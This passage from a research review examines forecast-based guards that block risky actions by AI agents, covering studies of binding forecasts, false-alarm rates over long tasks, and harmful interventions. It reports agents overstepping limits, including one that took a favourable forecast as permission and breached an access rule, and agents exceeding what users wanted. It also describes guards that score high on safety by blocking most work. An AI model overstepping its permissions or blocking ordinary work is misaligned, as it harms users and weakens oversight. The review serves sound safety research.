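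In the office work, optional forecasts lowered the safety scores of two models and raised those of the other two. Binding forecasts raised the scores of all four by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but task completion fell for three of them, by up to 8.4 points. In the household tasks, binding forecasts increased the share of tasks that the agent demonstrably finished safely from 20% to 33% for one model, and reduced it for the others. Agents making binding forecasts used 6.3 times as many tokens as agents making no forecasts in the office work, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

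Optional forecasts had little chance to help because the agents asked for one in at most 47% of office tasks and 16% of household tasks. Some agents also took a favourable forecast as permission. One agent filed a compliance report after the predictor found no problem, but the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

Zhao and colleagues then interfered with the binding forecasts to see whether their content mattered. For Qwen3.5-27B in the office work, the scores were as follows:

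| Condition | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional forecasts | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Binding forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Binding, with unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Binding, with the risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Binding, with each action first tried in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety was at least as high with corrupted forecasts as with normal ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the guarded agents were not faithfully using the forecasts' content. The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers replaced the explanation but kept the risk judgement that the gate relied on. The gate could still have blocked the right actions, even though the agent no longer received the real explanation.

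Reversing the judgement should make the gate admit risky actions and block harmless ones. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but 4.7 for completion. Since most actions are harmless, the agent presumably got very little done and had few opportunities to break a rule. A guard can therefore earn a high safety score by blocking most of what the agent tries to do, and the score means little unless researchers also report how much work the agent completed.

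Trying each action in a copy of the environment replaces the forecast with the action's real effect. This raised Gemini's safety score by ten points compared with ordinary binding forecasts, but did not improve the scores of Qwen or GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent may still break a rule later, even when the guard has the exact result of the next action.

The researchers also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, having them predict up to six actions ahead in the office work and three in the household tasks. For several predictors, recall (the share of risky actions they flagged) fell sharply beyond the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can be high even when recall is low. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every action harmless is 95% accurate but flags none of the risky ones.

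This was a strict test, because a predictor had to identify which future action would be risky, whereas a guard may only need to detect danger somewhere ahead. Recall also stayed fairly stable for one predictor, Qwen-AgentWorld, when it assessed later steps directly. But six actions is a very short horizon for an agent that takes 500.

### Why both studies can be right

Vanguard was trained on tens of thousands of examples to forecast danger, while Zhao and colleagues mostly used general-purpose models without extra training. Such training can greatly reduce false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43% to 98% for the general-purpose models it tested.

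The tasks and measures also differed. Most of the *JANUS* benchmarks are designed to lead the agent into harm, and without a guard it often causes harm. In more ordinary work, a guard has less harm to prevent and more useful work to disrupt. *JANUS* counts the tasks that end in harm, while Zhao and colleagues' office score subtracts points for each breach of a boundary. *JANUS* measured the completion of ordinary tasks on only one benchmark, where the agent completed 68% of 97 tasks both with Vanguard and without a guard. A sample that small could easily miss a loss of several percentage points.

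The studies consistently show that a guard that can block actions can improve safety on digital work. Zhao and colleagues' results are the better guide for a company that plans to use an ordinary model to make forecasts. Vanguard shows what a specialised guard can do about risks that resemble its training data. Its performance on unfamiliar risks is less certain, because the team's list of typical agent errors draws on the papers that introduced two of the four benchmarks.

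### False alarms over long tasks

If its errors are independent, a guard that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps will interrupt about 99% of harmless 500-step tasks (1 − 0.99^500), five times each on average. To interrupt only 5% of them, it could wrongly block at most about one harmless step in 10,000.

If the errors cluster, the guard interrupts fewer tasks. For instance, a guard that misinterprets one task in 50 and blocks half of that task's steps also blocks 1% of harmless steps, but it interrupts only 2% of tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that accurate probabilities for single steps do not combine into accurate ones for a whole trajectory.

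*E-valuator* (2025) avoids the problem by setting the alarm threshold on whole runs. A developer collects harmless runs, notes the highest risk score in each, and picks a threshold that only, say, 5% of them exceeded, with a small margin for sampling error. This works regardless of how the errors cluster, provided that later runs resemble the collected ones. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so the threshold has to rise with length, which makes the guard miss more harmful runs.

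How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for the company's coding agent that judges each proposed action instead of forecasting later ones. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if errors were independent and the guard checked 500 actions per task, it would wrongly block at least one action in about 87% of harmless tasks.

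When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The guard missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

Passing every warning to a person would be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic guard blocked 89% of the same commands.

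Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have taken less care with a practice project than with their own work. But real users also approve 97% of such requests. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) adds that repeated false warnings can make people trust a monitor less.

### When stepping in makes things worse

Even an accurate warning can lead to a harmful intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The researchers then let it interrupt the agents by undoing the last action or adding a warning. On a set of research questions, these interruptions cut one agent's success rate by at least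 25 percentage points.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interrupting it turned 12% of its failures into successes but 56% of its successes into failures, for a net gain in its success rate of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56). If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small pilot like this before deploying any system that interrupts agents.

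The formula gives equal weight to a rescued run and a spoiled one, which is wrong when the failure is serious harm. When such harm is rare, a guard may spoil a hundred or more harmless runs for each harm it prevents. That may be worthwhile if it saves a school's only copies of its records, but not if it saves a charity £200.

A risk score also isn't enough for a guard to choose the right response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed the same moments in simulated household tasks and tried different responses. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the best response was to hand the task to an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%. They then trained a controller on these outcomes. On 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the helper, this controller handed over 35% of tasks and had a success rate of 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for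 a controller that relied on the risk of failure.

Sometimes a warning comes too late for any response to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored saved moments from 66 failed runs of a simulated robot. They found a moment from which the robot had roughly an even chance of success if it continued in only 14 runs. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also try a scripted recovery. In the other 32, neither option gave it that chance at any of the moments tested. Like the two studies of household agents, this one measured task failure, not harm to people, but timing matters for harm too, as it did for the school's records.

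### Judging the forecast

A forecast can correctly describe what an agent will do without revealing that the action is harmful. Vanguard's first stage is instructed to predict the agent's actions and their immediate outcomes, but not to call them harmful. For the school's agent, a perfect first-stage forecast would be that it will shorten the backup period and tell the bursar that the bill will fall. The second stage would still have to work out that the old records will be lost.

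It would also have to decide whether the loss matters. If the school had a legal duty to delete former pupils' records, it might welcome the loss. No forecast can settle this, because the answer depends on what the school wants and what it owes to other people. Chen and colleagues write that "State prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction", so they have SafePred compare its predictions with written rules. But someone has to write those rules, and the rules may not cover a case like this one.

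Some evidence suggests that judgement is already a serious weakness. Vanguard's rates on LPS-Bench correspond to about 43 harmful outcomes in 570 tasks when it used its own forecasts and about 30 when it was given the true future. Giving it the true future therefore prevented less than a third of the remaining failures, and some of that improvement may be luck, since each figure comes from a single evaluation. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its guard had detected the danger, such as a deletion, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

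In one of Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, a guard stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard again identified the hazard but rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and allowed the pour, which failed the safety check.

The actions of more capable agents would be harder to judge. Vanguard learned what counts as unsafe from GPT-5.5's labels, so it may well miss the kinds of harm that GPT-5.5 misses. If neither people nor other models understand the effects of an agent's actions, nobody can label the training examples reliably. An overseer using MONA would have the same difficulty judging those actions.

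### A test with swapped forecasts

Researchers could test whether forecasts prevent harm, and what limits them if they don't, by giving the same guard different information about the same tasks. They could reuse the simulated office and add a few tasks with a kind of delayed harm that the guard wasn't trained on. Before each action the guard checks, they would copy the run to see what would happen without a block. Each copy would run for several simulated months after the agent finished, long enough for a backup system to erase its files.

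| What the guard receives | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Only the record so far, with equal room to reason about it | How much a guard can do without a forecast |
| A forecast from a different but similar task | Whether any plausible forecast has the same effect |
| Its own forecast | What the guard could achieve in real use |
| A true account of the agent's later actions | Whether better forecasts of the agent would help |
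| A true account of the later consequences as well | Whether the guard can recognise harm when it is told the outcome |

The researchers would adjust each version to interrupt the same share of harmless tasks, since otherwise a guard could look safest just by interrupting the most. Judges who didn't know which version was used would assess the harm, and the researchers would also report how much work was completed and how much computing each version used. They would need about 1,100 tasks per version to reliably distinguish a 4% rate of harm from a 2% rate. They would repeat the test with tasks of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, and with agents more capable than the guard.

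If the guard's own forecasts prevented no more harm than the swapped ones, their content would not be helping. If giving the guard a true account of the agent's actions prevented much more harm, developers should concentrate on better forecasts. If only the account of the consequences helped, the guard would need a better model of the world around the agent. And if a lot of harm still occurred when the guard was given the consequences in time to prevent them, better prediction would not be enough, because the guard would still lack information about what people want to protect.
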